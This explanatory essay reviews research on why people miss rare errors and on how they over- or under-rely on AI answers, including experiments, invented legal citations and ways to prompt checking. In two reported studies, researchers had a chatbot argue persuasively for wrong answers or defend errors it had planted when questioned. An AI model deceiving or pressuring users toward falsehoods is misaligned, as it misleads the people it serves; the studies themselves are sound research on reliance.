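People miss rare problems even when looking for them is their only task. Psychologists have found two separate patterns. The vigilance decrement is a decline in how well people detect targets the longer they watch. An editor would spot fewer mistakes in her second hour than in her first. The low-prevalence effect is a tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. It could make an editor who has just started reading miss the only mistake in an otherwise clean manuscript.

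### Two hours in front of a clock

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory study of vigilance in 1948, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the research since then. People watched a clock hand that moved one step a second. They had to report when it made a double step, which happened 24 times an hour at irregular intervals, or about once every 150 steps.

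*The Influence of Error Density on Error Detection Efficiency* (Ahr, 1959) reports that Mackworth's watchers detected 84.3%, 74.2%, 73.2% and 72.0% of signals in the successive half-hours of a two-hour watch. Most of the decline came between the first and second half-hours. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective attention comes from this line of research, but the watchers still detected 72% of signals in the last half-hour.

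A double step lasted only a moment, so a watcher who missed it had no second chance. Donald Broadbent, another British psychologist, used signals that stayed until somebody noticed them. Ahr reports that the average time people took to notice them did not increase during the session, although it became more variable. A false sentence on a screen is more like Broadbent's signals than Mackworth's.

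Ahr also describes an experiment in which Deese and Ormond varied the number of targets on a simulated radar screen during a three-hour watch. People detected 46% of the targets when 10 appeared an hour and 88% when 40 did. They therefore missed about as many targets an hour at the lower rate (about 5.4) as at the higher one (about 4.8).

### Seeing less or reporting less

The most popular explanation of the vigilance decrement is that watching uses up attention faster than the mind can replenish it. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls this theory qualitative and vague at best. A rival explanation is that people have so little to do that they get bored and their minds wander. But people are usually worse at detecting targets when they have more events per minute to inspect, which is the opposite of what the boredom theory predicts.

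It is also possible that watchers see just as well as before but become less willing to report what they see. After a long run of single steps, someone who thinks she saw a double step may decide she imagined it.

Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell signals from everything else. The criterion is how much evidence she needs before she reports a signal. If her criterion becomes stricter, she reports fewer signals but also raises fewer false alarms. If her sensitivity falls, she misses more signals even when her rate of false alarms stays the same.

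Recent analyses also consider lapses, moments when a person isn't paying attention and would miss even an obvious signal. Researchers can estimate how common lapses are by including some very easy signals. Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley (2021), in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, compared the first and last four minutes of a watch. They found decisive evidence of more lapses and strong evidence of a stricter criterion, but only "anecdotal" evidence, a statistical term for very weak support, that sensitivity fell.

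*Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance* reanalyzes data from 553 people doing a different task and attributes the decline to the same two causes. *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task* adds a third cause, a change in how people guess when they haven't been paying attention. Most of the decline therefore seems to come from lapses and caution, and little from a real loss of sensitivity.

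### Searching for a hammer

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported an experiment in which people searched for tools in cluttered images, somewhat like X-rays of luggage. Each image stayed on the screen until they answered. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The researchers suggested that people had become used to answering "no" and were giving up sooner than it usually takes to find a tool.

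Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), suspected that many people who missed rare targets had seen them but had already pressed the wrong key. They asked 20 people to search for tools among toys, birds, clothes and fruit, and gave half of them a key for correcting their previous answer.

| Images with a tool | Tools missed without a correction key | Tools missed with one |
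|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before making corrections, people with the extra key had missed 8%, 19% and 27% of targets, similar to people without it. People without the key also slowed down after a miss, although nobody told them they had made one. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity does not affect the error rate when people can correct themselves.

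That conclusion is too strong for the data. Misses still rose from 4% to 10% in the group with the key. The rise was not statistically significant, but the group had only ten people, and each saw just 20 tools at the lowest prevalence.

Wolfe's group had also tried penalising people for answering too fast, and misses stayed high. Fleck and Mitroff replied that people may have waited before starting to search. A later experiment by Wolfe and Van Wert is harder to explain by haste. According to their summary, which Schneier reproduces in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, people raised more false alarms when 98% of simulated bags contained a target, but they did not answer "yes" any faster. So the shift towards the common answer can't come only from haste. Later work, including a 2009 study by Van Wert and colleagues, suggests that hasty key presses account for a fairly small part of the low-prevalence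 effect.

### What an ideal reader would miss

The low-prevalence effect can look like carelessness, but a perfectly rational searcher would show it too. Suppose a reader gives every claim in an AI's answers a score for how wrong it seems. The scores of true claims follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of false claims follow the same curve, shifted up by d′, which is her sensitivity. She treats a claim as false if its score is above her criterion. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, she makes the fewest mistakes when:

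criterion = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′

Here p is the share of claims that are false. With a sensitivity of 2 and half of the claims false, the last term is zero and the criterion is 1. She then misses 16% of the false claims and doubts 16% of the true ones. If only 1% of claims are false, the criterion rises to 3.3. Most false claims score below that, so she misses about 90% of them, and she doubts only about one true claim in 2,000.

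Missing nine false claims in ten is the best she can do by this measure, because there are so many true claims she could wrongly doubt. In 10,000 claims, 100 of them false, she makes about 95 mistakes. If she had kept her criterion at 1, she would have caught 84 of the false claims but doubted nearly 1,600 true ones. If she had accepted every claim unread, she would have made 100 mistakes, only about five more.

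If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the fraction in the formula becomes (1 − p)/(kp), which lowers the criterion when k is greater than 1. The table gives rounded figures for the same 10,000 claims, with harm measured in units of one false alarm.

| Criterion | False claims missed | True claims doubted | Cost if k = 1 | Cost if k = 10 | Cost if k = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 90 | 5 | 95 | 910 | 8,900 |
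| 2.1 | 56 | 160 | 210 | 720 | 5,700 |
| 1.0 | 16 | 1,570 | 1,590 | 1,730 | 3,100 |

When k is 99, the greater harm of a miss exactly offsets the rarity of false claims, and the best criterion is 1 again. If each false alarm takes a lawyer three minutes to search, this means that missing an invented case would lose her about five hours. She should then be suspicious enough to look up about one real case in six, though those searches will find nothing wrong. If she instead accepts every case that is probably real, she will miss most of the invented ones.

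### How far people shift

People become stricter when targets are rare, but generally by less than the formula prescribes. Fleck and Mitroff's group without the correction key had false alarm rates of 0.70%, 0.22% and 0.06%. Together with the misses, these rates imply a sensitivity of about 3.7 at all three prevalence levels. The criterion rose by about 0.8 from the highest prevalence to the lowest, compared with an ideal rise of about 1.0. These estimates are rough because the group raised fewer than ten false alarms at each level.

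Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested the effect in a hospital's breast-screening service. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. The additions raised the share of mammograms showing cancer from 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one session, where half showed cancer.

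The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the session. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six readers later found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic, at 20% compared with 27%, but that difference could have been due to chance.

By these figures, the radiologists' criterion was about 0.4 higher in the clinic than in the session, while the ideal shift under the formula is about 3. Giving missed cancers more weight than false alarms would lower the ideal criterion in both settings, so it doesn't explain the gap. The radiologists' measured sensitivity was also lower in the clinic, at about 1.4 compared with 1.8 in the session. They may have ended their searches sooner in the clinic, although pooling readers with different criteria would also lower measured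 sensitivity.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. That addresses the concern that effort explains the difference, but a false alarm in the session could not send a healthy woman for more tests, which may be part of why the radiologists reported more cancers there.

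Some medical studies don't find more misses when targets are rare. In an earlier laboratory study, David Gur and colleagues found that prevalence had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. But Evans and colleagues point out that the accuracy measure can stay the same when the criterion shifts, and a reanalysis found changes in the readers' confidence consistent with such a shift. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare targets even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. Signal detection theory predicts a small effect for easy tasks, since an obvious target exceeds even a strict criterion.

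*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the low-prevalence effect has also been found in airport screeners and in drivers watching for road hazards. How often each kind of target appears seems to matter, as well as how often targets appear overall. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players of the mobile game Airport Scanner spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which could explain some of the gap.

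### Rare mistakes in text

Ahr tested the effect on text in 1959. He asked 216 students to proofread a chapter on Canada's geography, reading it only once, and mark every typing error. Six groups of 36 received versions with different numbers of errors. The table gives the results for the first ten pages, with the last column calculated from the others.

| Errors per five pages | Share detected | Errors missed per five pages |
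|---|---|---|
| 6 | 71% | 1.8 |
| 9 | 73% | 2.4 |
| 15 | 78% | 3.2 |
| 30 | 86% | 4.2 |
| 60 | 85% | 8.8 |
| 120 | 79% | 24.8 |

The number of errors in the text fell by 80%, from 30 to 6, but the number of missed errors fell by only 58%. The students whose text had the fewest errors still missed the fewest.

In Ahr's study, false alarms did not fall steadily as errors became rarer, so a stricter criterion is probably not the whole explanation. For the last five pages, he switched a third of each group to 6 errors, a third to 30 and a third to 120. Detection then ranged only from about 74% to 80%, and neither the new number of errors nor the old one had a significant effect. Rarity may therefore have a fairly weak effect on how well people detect errors in text.

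Ahr also describes an experiment by Weldon and colleagues, in which people checked whether someone had set dials correctly. They caught about 81% of the wrong settings when 1.7% of settings were wrong, and at least 95% when 13% or more were. This task is more like checking an AI's work than looking for tools is, because people compared an output with what it should have been.

Unlike a typing error, a hallucination can be perfectly spelled. No experiment seems to have varied only how rare a chatbot's false statements are and measured the share that careful readers catch. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how well 560 people detected hallucinations, but they varied the search results people had and the severity of the errors.

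### Checking an AI's answers

The low-prevalence effect suggests that readers catch a smaller share of errors as models improve, whereas the earlier arithmetic on uncaught errors held that share constant. For the ideal reader with a sensitivity of 2 who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, cutting false claims from 2% to 1% raises the share she misses from 83% to 90%. Uncaught errors then fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

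In the 2005 tool search, making targets 50 times rarer cut the share of images with a missed tool by a factor of only about 12, from 3.5% to 0.3%. So the low-prevalence effect would usually reduce the benefit of a better model without cancelling it, unless readers also check fewer answers. Deese and Ormond's radar watch is an exception, but its targets could disappear before the watcher looked at them.

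How much rarity matters also depends on how people check. Someone who skims an answer for anything that sounds wrong has weak evidence, so her expectations strongly influence what she notices. Looking up a case in a complete legal database gives much clearer evidence. With a sensitivity of 6, the ideal reader misses only about 1% of false claims even when 1% of claims are false. Checking whether a real judgment supports a model's summary of it probably gives evidence somewhere between the two.

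Readers could also err in the opposite direction. In 2018, David Levari and colleagues found that when blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. A reader who seldom finds a false claim might likewise start to treat clumsy wording as an error. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) examines whether feedback helps determine which way people shift. Chatbot users get little feedback, but that doesn't guarantee they will become more suspicious, since Fleck and Mitroff gave none and still found more misses when targets were rare.

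Adding more readers may not help much if they all expect the text to be right. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from students who classified images of blood cells as cancerous or not. The students knew what share of the cells were cancerous. When that share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and majority votes among seven students missed even more. Majority voting increases errors when the typical voter is wrong more than half the time. A team that investigated whenever any one member had doubts would catch more errors but also spend more time on false alarms.

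## What people do when the assistant is an AI

Researchers can test whether people check a better AI less by giving some people a more accurate AI than others and comparing how they treat its mistakes, but few have done so. The best-known attempt is Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper on professional recruiters, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. The recruiters used a prediction program rather than a chatbot, but like chatbot users, they could accept the AI's answer or work out their own.

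### Recruiters with a better or a worse AI

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to read 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested adults' mathematics, so he knew the right decision for each one. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

One group worked without AI. Each of the others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and Dell'Acqua told them roughly how accurate their AI was. The recruiters judged 12 practice applications with feedback, then the remaining 32 without it. The table covers those 32 and combines the averages for recruiters without AI with Dell'Acqua's estimates of how much each AI changed those averages.

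| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | AI always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 60% longer on each application than those with the 85% AI. They did not open significantly more of the applicant's details, so they spent most of the extra time reading or thinking about the same information.

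The paper is famous for a different result, that people with the better AI made worse decisions. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the findings "clear and striking", but the gap in correct decisions was one percentage point, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. Dell'Acqua also used a ten-point score that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. On that score, recruiters with the 75% AI did about 0.2 points better than those with the better AI, a difference that was borderline statistically significant.

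Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, raises two further objections. Recruiters with the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it, about 11 points more often than they were. The instructions also differed in more than the accuracy figure. Recruiters with the better AI read that it had made "a few mistakes" and that its makers were "very pleased", while the others read "some mistakes" and "pleased". Nobody can tell which of these differences the recruiters responded to. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but is more optimistic about the result on time and effort.

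Dell'Acqua does not report how many of the AI's wrong recommendations the recruiters accepted, but the number can be estimated from the averages. In 100 applications, the 85% AI makes 15 wrong recommendations. Recruiters rejected about 26 of its recommendations and made about 26 wrong decisions, so they must have accepted about 7 of the 15 wrong recommendations and rejected about 18 of the 85 right ones. The same calculation for the 75% AI gives only 1 or 2 accepted out of 25 wrong ones. By this estimate, recruiters accepted about five times as many wrong recommendations from the better AI, even though it made 10 fewer.

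That would be strong evidence that better AI can increase uncaught errors, but the figure for the 75% AI is hard to believe. A recruiter who ignored that AI and was right 72% of the time would still agree with it about 61% of the time by chance, if her mistakes were unrelated to the AI's. The recruiters who used it agreed with it only 53% of the time. For the figure to be right, they would have had to go against the AI deliberately and be extremely good at choosing when. It seems more likely that some of the published averages are inconsistent with each other, so the experiment is much better evidence about time and deference than about errors.

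Dell'Acqua also offers a mathematical model in which a better AI can lead to worse decisions. Like the earlier checking rule, it assumes that people make an effort only when the expected gain outweighs the effort. It also assumes that anyone who makes the effort decides correctly. Decisions are therefore perfect with a useless AI, because everyone has to think, and with a perfect AI, because nobody needs to. People make mistakes only when the AI's quality is between these extremes. Real recruiters working alone were right 72% of the time, so a weak AI that forces people to think would help much less than the model suggests.

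### Students and a chatbot with a record

The closest equivalent with a language model is a set of four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). In the first three, undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. The first four discussions gave the chatbot a record of being right or wrong, and the fifth tested what the students had learned from that record.

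The third experiment was the hardest test for the chatbot. On the last question, the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer, and students had already chosen the right one with an average confidence of 95%. The table shows how often students who talked with the chatbot switched to the wrong answer.

| | Chatbot right four times before | Chatbot wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer after each discussion | 67% | 21% |
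| Students did not learn the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

When students received feedback, a chatbot's good record made them about three times as likely to accept a wrong answer. The more reliable chatbot can still mislead people less often, because it gives fewer wrong answers. If a chatbot is always wrong and people accept 21% of its answers, it misleads them on 21% of questions. A chatbot whose wrong answers they accept 67% of the time misleads them less often if it is wrong on fewer than 31% of questions.

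The first experiment allows a less extreme comparison, because some students used a chatbot that had been right half the time. On questions they were unsure about, these students accepted 71% of its false claims, compared with 96% among students whose chatbot had always been right until then. At those rates, a chatbot that improved from 50% wrong to less than 37% wrong would mislead people less often. Each figure comes from only about 20 students, but both fit the earlier arithmetic, in which people who already miss most errors benefit from nearly any large improvement in the model.

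Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no significant difference to whether students followed it. In the second experiment, which also used questions students were unsure about, they followed it about 90% of the time whether it had previously been always right, right half the time or never right. Students did rate the always-right chatbot as wrong less often.

Most chatbot use probably resembles the condition without feedback, since people usually ask about things they don't know. If students couldn't tell a chatbot that was always right from one that was always wrong, ordinary users are unlikely to notice from the answers alone that a new model makes errors 2% of the time instead of 5%. Their checking may therefore depend more on a model's reputation than on its error rate. However, the students had only four short conversations, while people who use chatbots regularly for years eventually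 find out about some mistakes.

Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in a chatbot and lose it when they see evidence of errors, rather than building trust gradually. Their third experiment fits this conclusion less well. After the same four right answers, students accepted a wrong answer 67% of the time if they had received feedback, but only 38% of the time if they had not. Confirmation that the chatbot was right seems to have increased their reliance on it. But feedback also showed them that they had been wrong about two answers they felt sure of, so they may have lost some confidence in themselves.

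The fourth experiment compared the chatbot with human advisers. People followed the chatbot 83% of the time and the humans 65% of the time, and a good record helped the chatbot more than it helped the humans. In all four experiments, the researchers told the chatbot to be as persuasive as possible. A model that hallucinates in ordinary use has no such instruction, so people may follow it less often.

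Older experiments with prediction programs also found that people rely more on systems they believe to be accurate. But Jones and colleagues found no earlier studies of persuasion by language models that had systematically varied the model's accuracy. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) varies the number of errors and the difficulty of the tasks where they occur. It cites earlier work in which people judged an AI less accurate after it failed an easy task than after it failed a hard one. A model that stopped making mistakes on easy tasks but kept making them on hard ones could therefore gain more trust than its error rate justified.

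In both the recruiter and student experiments, people who knew that an AI was more accurate followed it more, including when it was wrong. But neither experiment compared two AIs that were both right nearly all the time, such as one at 95% and another at 98%. That comparison would be closer to the choice between recent models for everyday questions.

### How often people accept wrong answers

Many more studies measure how people respond to wrong answers from a single AI. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, by Shaw and Nave, uses the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting an AI's answers in place of one's own reasoning. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), participants in their study solved reasoning problems whose intuitive answer tends to be wrong. Some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly programmed to give either the right answer or a confident wrong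 one.

Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in an experiment with 359 people, those who consulted the chatbot followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8% of the time. In another experiment, a bonus combined with immediate feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong answers from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

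In the experiment with 359 people, participants rejected 20% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones, so they could tell them apart a little. This ability is less useful when errors are rare. If 5 answers in 100 were wrong, people who behaved the same way would reject 1 wrong answer and about 7 right ones. People who looked up the answers they doubted would usually find that the chatbot had been right, which might discourage them from checking again.

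Professional training does not prevent this. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians advice from ChatGPT on six written cases. All had taken a course on using AI. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the other half. Part of the gap may come from missing out on good advice in those three cases rather than from being misled. The trial can't separate the two because no group worked without AI.

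The choice of questions strongly affects the results of such studies. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), when a model gave no explanation or sources, people agreed with its wrong answers 78.2% of the time and with its right ones only 67.2% of the time. They also spent less time on the wrong ones. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, so the model's errors often matched what people already believed. They warn that this result probably comes from their materials and may not apply elsewhere.

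*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence and was wrong more often than right. People adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When people rejected a wrong suggestion, their own answer was right only 28.9% of the time.

In these studies, people accepted between about a fifth and nearly all of the AI's wrong answers, depending on how hard the questions were, how sure people felt beforehand and whether they received feedback. In several of the studies, the AI was wrong at least half the time, far more often than current models are on ordinary questions. If the low-prevalence effect applies to chatbot answers, people will catch a smaller share of errors in daily use than they did in these experiments.

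### Who checks, and how

Someone who accepts a wrong answer may not have checked it, or may have checked it and missed the error. A table of 18 studies in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) shows that researchers rarely separate the two. All 18 examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism, meaning whether people recognise that an answer may need checking. None of the table's descriptions mentions that the study varied how often the AI was wrong.

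The experiment by Yazan and colleagues is one of the few studies to record checking directly. They asked 199 people six factual questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could use any website, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

Most people either checked all six answers by opening at least one page that wasn't an AI tool (82 people) or never did so (63). The other 54 checked only some answers this way. Whether or not an answer was right, people checked less if they generally trusted chatbots and more if they thought the question was too hard for the chatbot.

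If these habits are stable, uncaught errors will fall in proportion to the model's errors. A better model would increase uncaught errors only if it led many people who always check to stop checking entirely. But the experiment took place in a single sitting, so it can't show whether years of good answers would cause that change.

Opening more ordinary web pages did not make people more accurate. The researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict, such as which country has the most forest per person. The chatbot's wrong answer was French Guiana, which does have more forest per person than any country but is a French territory. A reader who looked this up could easily find a page that seemed to confirm the mistake. For questions like these, frequent checking does little good because a check is unlikely to catch the error.

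People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate. But they did no better on questions where they consulted more of these tools than usual, so other differences between people may explain the result. The sample was also unusual, because most people who started the survey quit when asked to install the tracking extension.

Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions that chatbots had answered badly. Newer models answered most of them correctly, so the researchers had to write nearly all of the questions themselves. As errors become rarer, researchers have to search harder for them or plant them, which makes experiments less like ordinary use.

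In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a chatbot's answers. They had 77 people use it to rank survival equipment, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The summary task had 11 errors and the travel task had 20, including false admission prices and places that weren't in the city. The chatbot defended its errors if anyone questioned them.

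The researchers recorded clicks, scrolling and typing, then looked for patterns linked to more errors in people's finished work. In the travel task, people who kept many errors copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who kept few did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted. In the other tasks, people who kept few errors tended to read the task carefully before starting, or to read the chatbot's answer once and then work alone. Some people who relied heavily on the chatbot hesitated at first, asked it a further question and then accepted its answer.

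These patterns are correlations, and the way the study measured over-reliance may account for some of them. In the travel task, it measured over-reliance as the share of planted errors that appeared in the final plan, so people who pasted more of the chatbot's text would usually score higher, even if they had read all of it. The researchers also began with 154 groups of similar behaviour and interpreted the 18 most strongly linked to high or low over-reliance, so some of the patterns may not appear in another sample. Copying without editing is still a plausible warning sign, and software could detect it while someone is working.

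### What people say about their own checking

In 2025, Hao-Ping Lee of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at least once a week, and who described 936 tasks they had used it for. The workers reported thinking less critically on tasks where they were more confident in the AI, and more critically where they were more confident in themselves.

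The survey can't show that confidence in AI makes people think less. Thinking less could instead keep people confident, because someone who never checks an AI's work will find few mistakes in it. The kind of task could also explain both answers. A worker who asks for a polite reply to an invitation can reasonably trust the AI and has little to think critically about. Participants also reported both their own confidence and their own thinking, so people who like to describe themselves as careful might report low confidence in AI and a lot of critical thinking, whatever they actually do.

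Workers may also misjudge how much they think. Someone who skims an answer and sees nothing wrong may remember having checked it. If surveyed, the inattentive students in the Berlin spacecraft experiments would probably have described themselves as careful checkers.

To show that confidence affects checking, researchers would have to vary people's confidence at random and then observe what they check. Dell'Acqua's experiment comes close, because he randomly assigned recruiters to AIs with different stated accuracy and measured how long they spent on each application. Recruiters who expected a better AI spent less time, which agrees with the survey.

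People can know that AI makes mistakes and still not look for them. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) found no significant difference between users and non-users of generative AI in how often they believed it makes mistakes. People who said they were very familiar with the technology had 2.64 times the odds of saying that it makes mistakes often or very often, compared with people who were not familiar with it. The survey question can't show whether they are right about how common errors are.

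No published survey or set of usage logs seems to have tracked how often the same people checked answers as models improved. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because tracking the same people is the only way to see whether checking falls over years of ordinary use. Companies that run chatbots could partly answer the question from logs of how often users open the sources a model cites. Those logs would not include checks made elsewhere, and would need adjusting for changes in how the chatbot displays its sources.

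### Good advice that people reject

People also make mistakes by rejecting right answers, and in some studies this lowers their accuracy more than accepting wrong ones does. Dell'Acqua's figures imply that recruiters using the 85% accurate AI accepted about 7 wrong recommendations per hundred applications but rejected about 18 right ones. They would have made about 40% fewer mistakes by following it every time.

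*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found a similar imbalance among teams that answered questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9% of opportunities to benefit from correct AI advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of cases where they started with the right answer. Both rates are far below the acceptance rates in the other studies, partly because they measure something different. Shaw and Nave counted everyone who followed a wrong answer, including people who would have been wrong anyway.

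Teams did much worse when one AI supported their own wrong answer, failing to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. A team that consults several AIs may therefore still choose the one that agrees with it.

In one part of *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who consulted a language model were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone. Blanchard and colleagues describe a similar result from a medical study, in which members of the public who used leading models identified relevant conditions less often than the models did alone, and no better than people using their ordinary resources. Some may have rejected good advice, but others may have left out symptoms or misunderstood the reply, so under-reliance may not explain the whole gap.

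In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether statements were true with help from an AI assistant. The kinds of help that raised accuracy most when the assistant was right also lowered it most when the assistant was wrong, so they brought no overall improvement. The overall effect depends on how often the AI is right, and the analysis covered cases where the model had low confidence. The same help would probably be worthwhile where the model is usually right.

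Under-reliance may do more harm as models improve. If a model is right 75% of the time, a user who rejects a random tenth of its answers rejects three right answers for each wrong one. If it is right 98% of the time, she rejects 49 right answers for each wrong one. A user who stayed as suspicious as before would avoid few errors and spend a lot of time replacing good answers. Some decline in suspicion is therefore sensible, but it is hard to tell whether people's suspicion declines too much.

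### Invented citations and the missing denominator

Outside experiments, most of the evidence comes from mistakes that became public. In October 2025, the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government that contained invented references and a fabricated quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte had used an OpenAI model for some of the work. A researcher at the University of Sydney noticed the errors after reading the published report. One of the invented references was to a book he had never heard of, attributed to a law professor at his own university.

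In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a customer relied on misleading information from the airline's chatbot. The tribunal held the airline responsible even though the correct information was elsewhere on the same website. Courts treat lawyers differently. Blanchard and colleagues note that judges have described invented authorities in court filings as failures of professional verification and have not accepted the tool's error as an excuse.

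These cases prove that people sometimes miss errors even when the stakes are high, but not how often this happens or whether it is becoming more common relative to how much people use AI. The largest collection, Charlotin's database of court decisions, grew by about 50 decisions a month in 2025, based on the counts given earlier. From late December to 10 October 2026, it grew by about 155 a month, roughly three times as fast. Models improved considerably over that period, so it might seem that lawyers had started checking much less.

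That conclusion doesn't follow, because the number of recorded cases depends on four things:

recorded errors = N × p × u × r

N is the number of times lawyers take a citation from a model, and p is the share of those citations that are wrong. u is the share of wrong citations that lawyers fail to catch before filing, and r is the share of filed errors that somebody later finds and a court records. The database gives only the product of all four, although u is the only one that describes how well lawyers check.

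The hypothetical figures below show how little can be learned from the product. Each year after the first, the model's error rate halves and the number of invented citations in filings triples.

| | Citations taken from models | Share invented | Share of invented citations not caught | Invented citations filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier year | 100,000 | 4% | 10% | 400 |
| Later year, less careful checking | 200,000 | 2% | 30% | 1,200 |
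| Later year, same checking | 600,000 | 2% | 10% | 1,200 |
| Later year, more careful checking | 1,200,000 | 2% | 5% | 1,200 |

The recorded number could also triple with no increase in filed errors if judges and opposing lawyers became three times as likely to find and report them. That seems plausible in part, since each well-publicised sanction gives other lawyers a reason to check their opponents' citations. Courts also rule some time after a filing, so some of the 2026 cases involve older models.

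A rising u could also reflect new users rather than growing complacency. If the first lawyers to adopt the models were enthusiasts who knew about hallucinations, and later adopters were not, the average share of errors caught would fall even if no individual lawyer checked less.

Other collections of incidents have the same limitation. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to label 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, and counted a report as over-reliance only when all three agreed. The number of such incidents rose between 2015 and 2025, while their share of all reported incidents stayed broadly steady. That share is measured against the number of reported incidents, not the number of times people used AI. It would stay the same if every kind of incident became ten times as common, or if journalists reported ten times as many of them.

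A law firm could measure the missing quantities, p and u, separately. It would need to save what its models produce, verify every citation in a random sample, and compare the results with what its lawyers filed. If it repeated this with the same lawyers after each change of model, it could see whether they were catching a smaller share of the errors.

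## What keeps people checking, and what it costs

If a law firm found that its lawyers were missing too many invented citations, it could get them to check more often, direct them to the answers most likely to be wrong, or make each check quicker and more reliable. None of these requires a better model, but they all take time, and some also lead people to reject right answers.

### Making people think before they accept

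Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt hasty judgements. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such steps with a simulated AI in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They analysed data from 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a replacement with a similar flavour. The AI misidentified the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

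Some versions of the system showed people the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others made them choose first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI was wrong, people followed its choice of ingredient 64% of the time if they saw it immediately, and 48% of the time with one of these extra steps. The share who chose the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, still well below the 49% who got it right without AI.

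Across all the meals, people did about equally well with and without forcing steps, choosing the right ingredient 57% and 56% of the time. Since forcing steps helped them do much better when the AI was wrong, people probably did somewhat worse with them when it was right. The published averages imply that accuracy on those meals dropped from about 72% to 67%, although they are too imprecise to rule out no drop. If the drop is real, forcing steps would lower overall accuracy once the AI was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. With an AI that accurate, they would be worthwhile only where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

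People rated the system as slightly more complex with forcing steps, but no more demanding. Those who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a company that kept only the features its users liked might remove the useful ones. Each person saw only 12 scored meals per version, which is too few to show whether the steps keep working. People who face a 30-second wait fifty times a day may well read email instead of checking the AI's answer.

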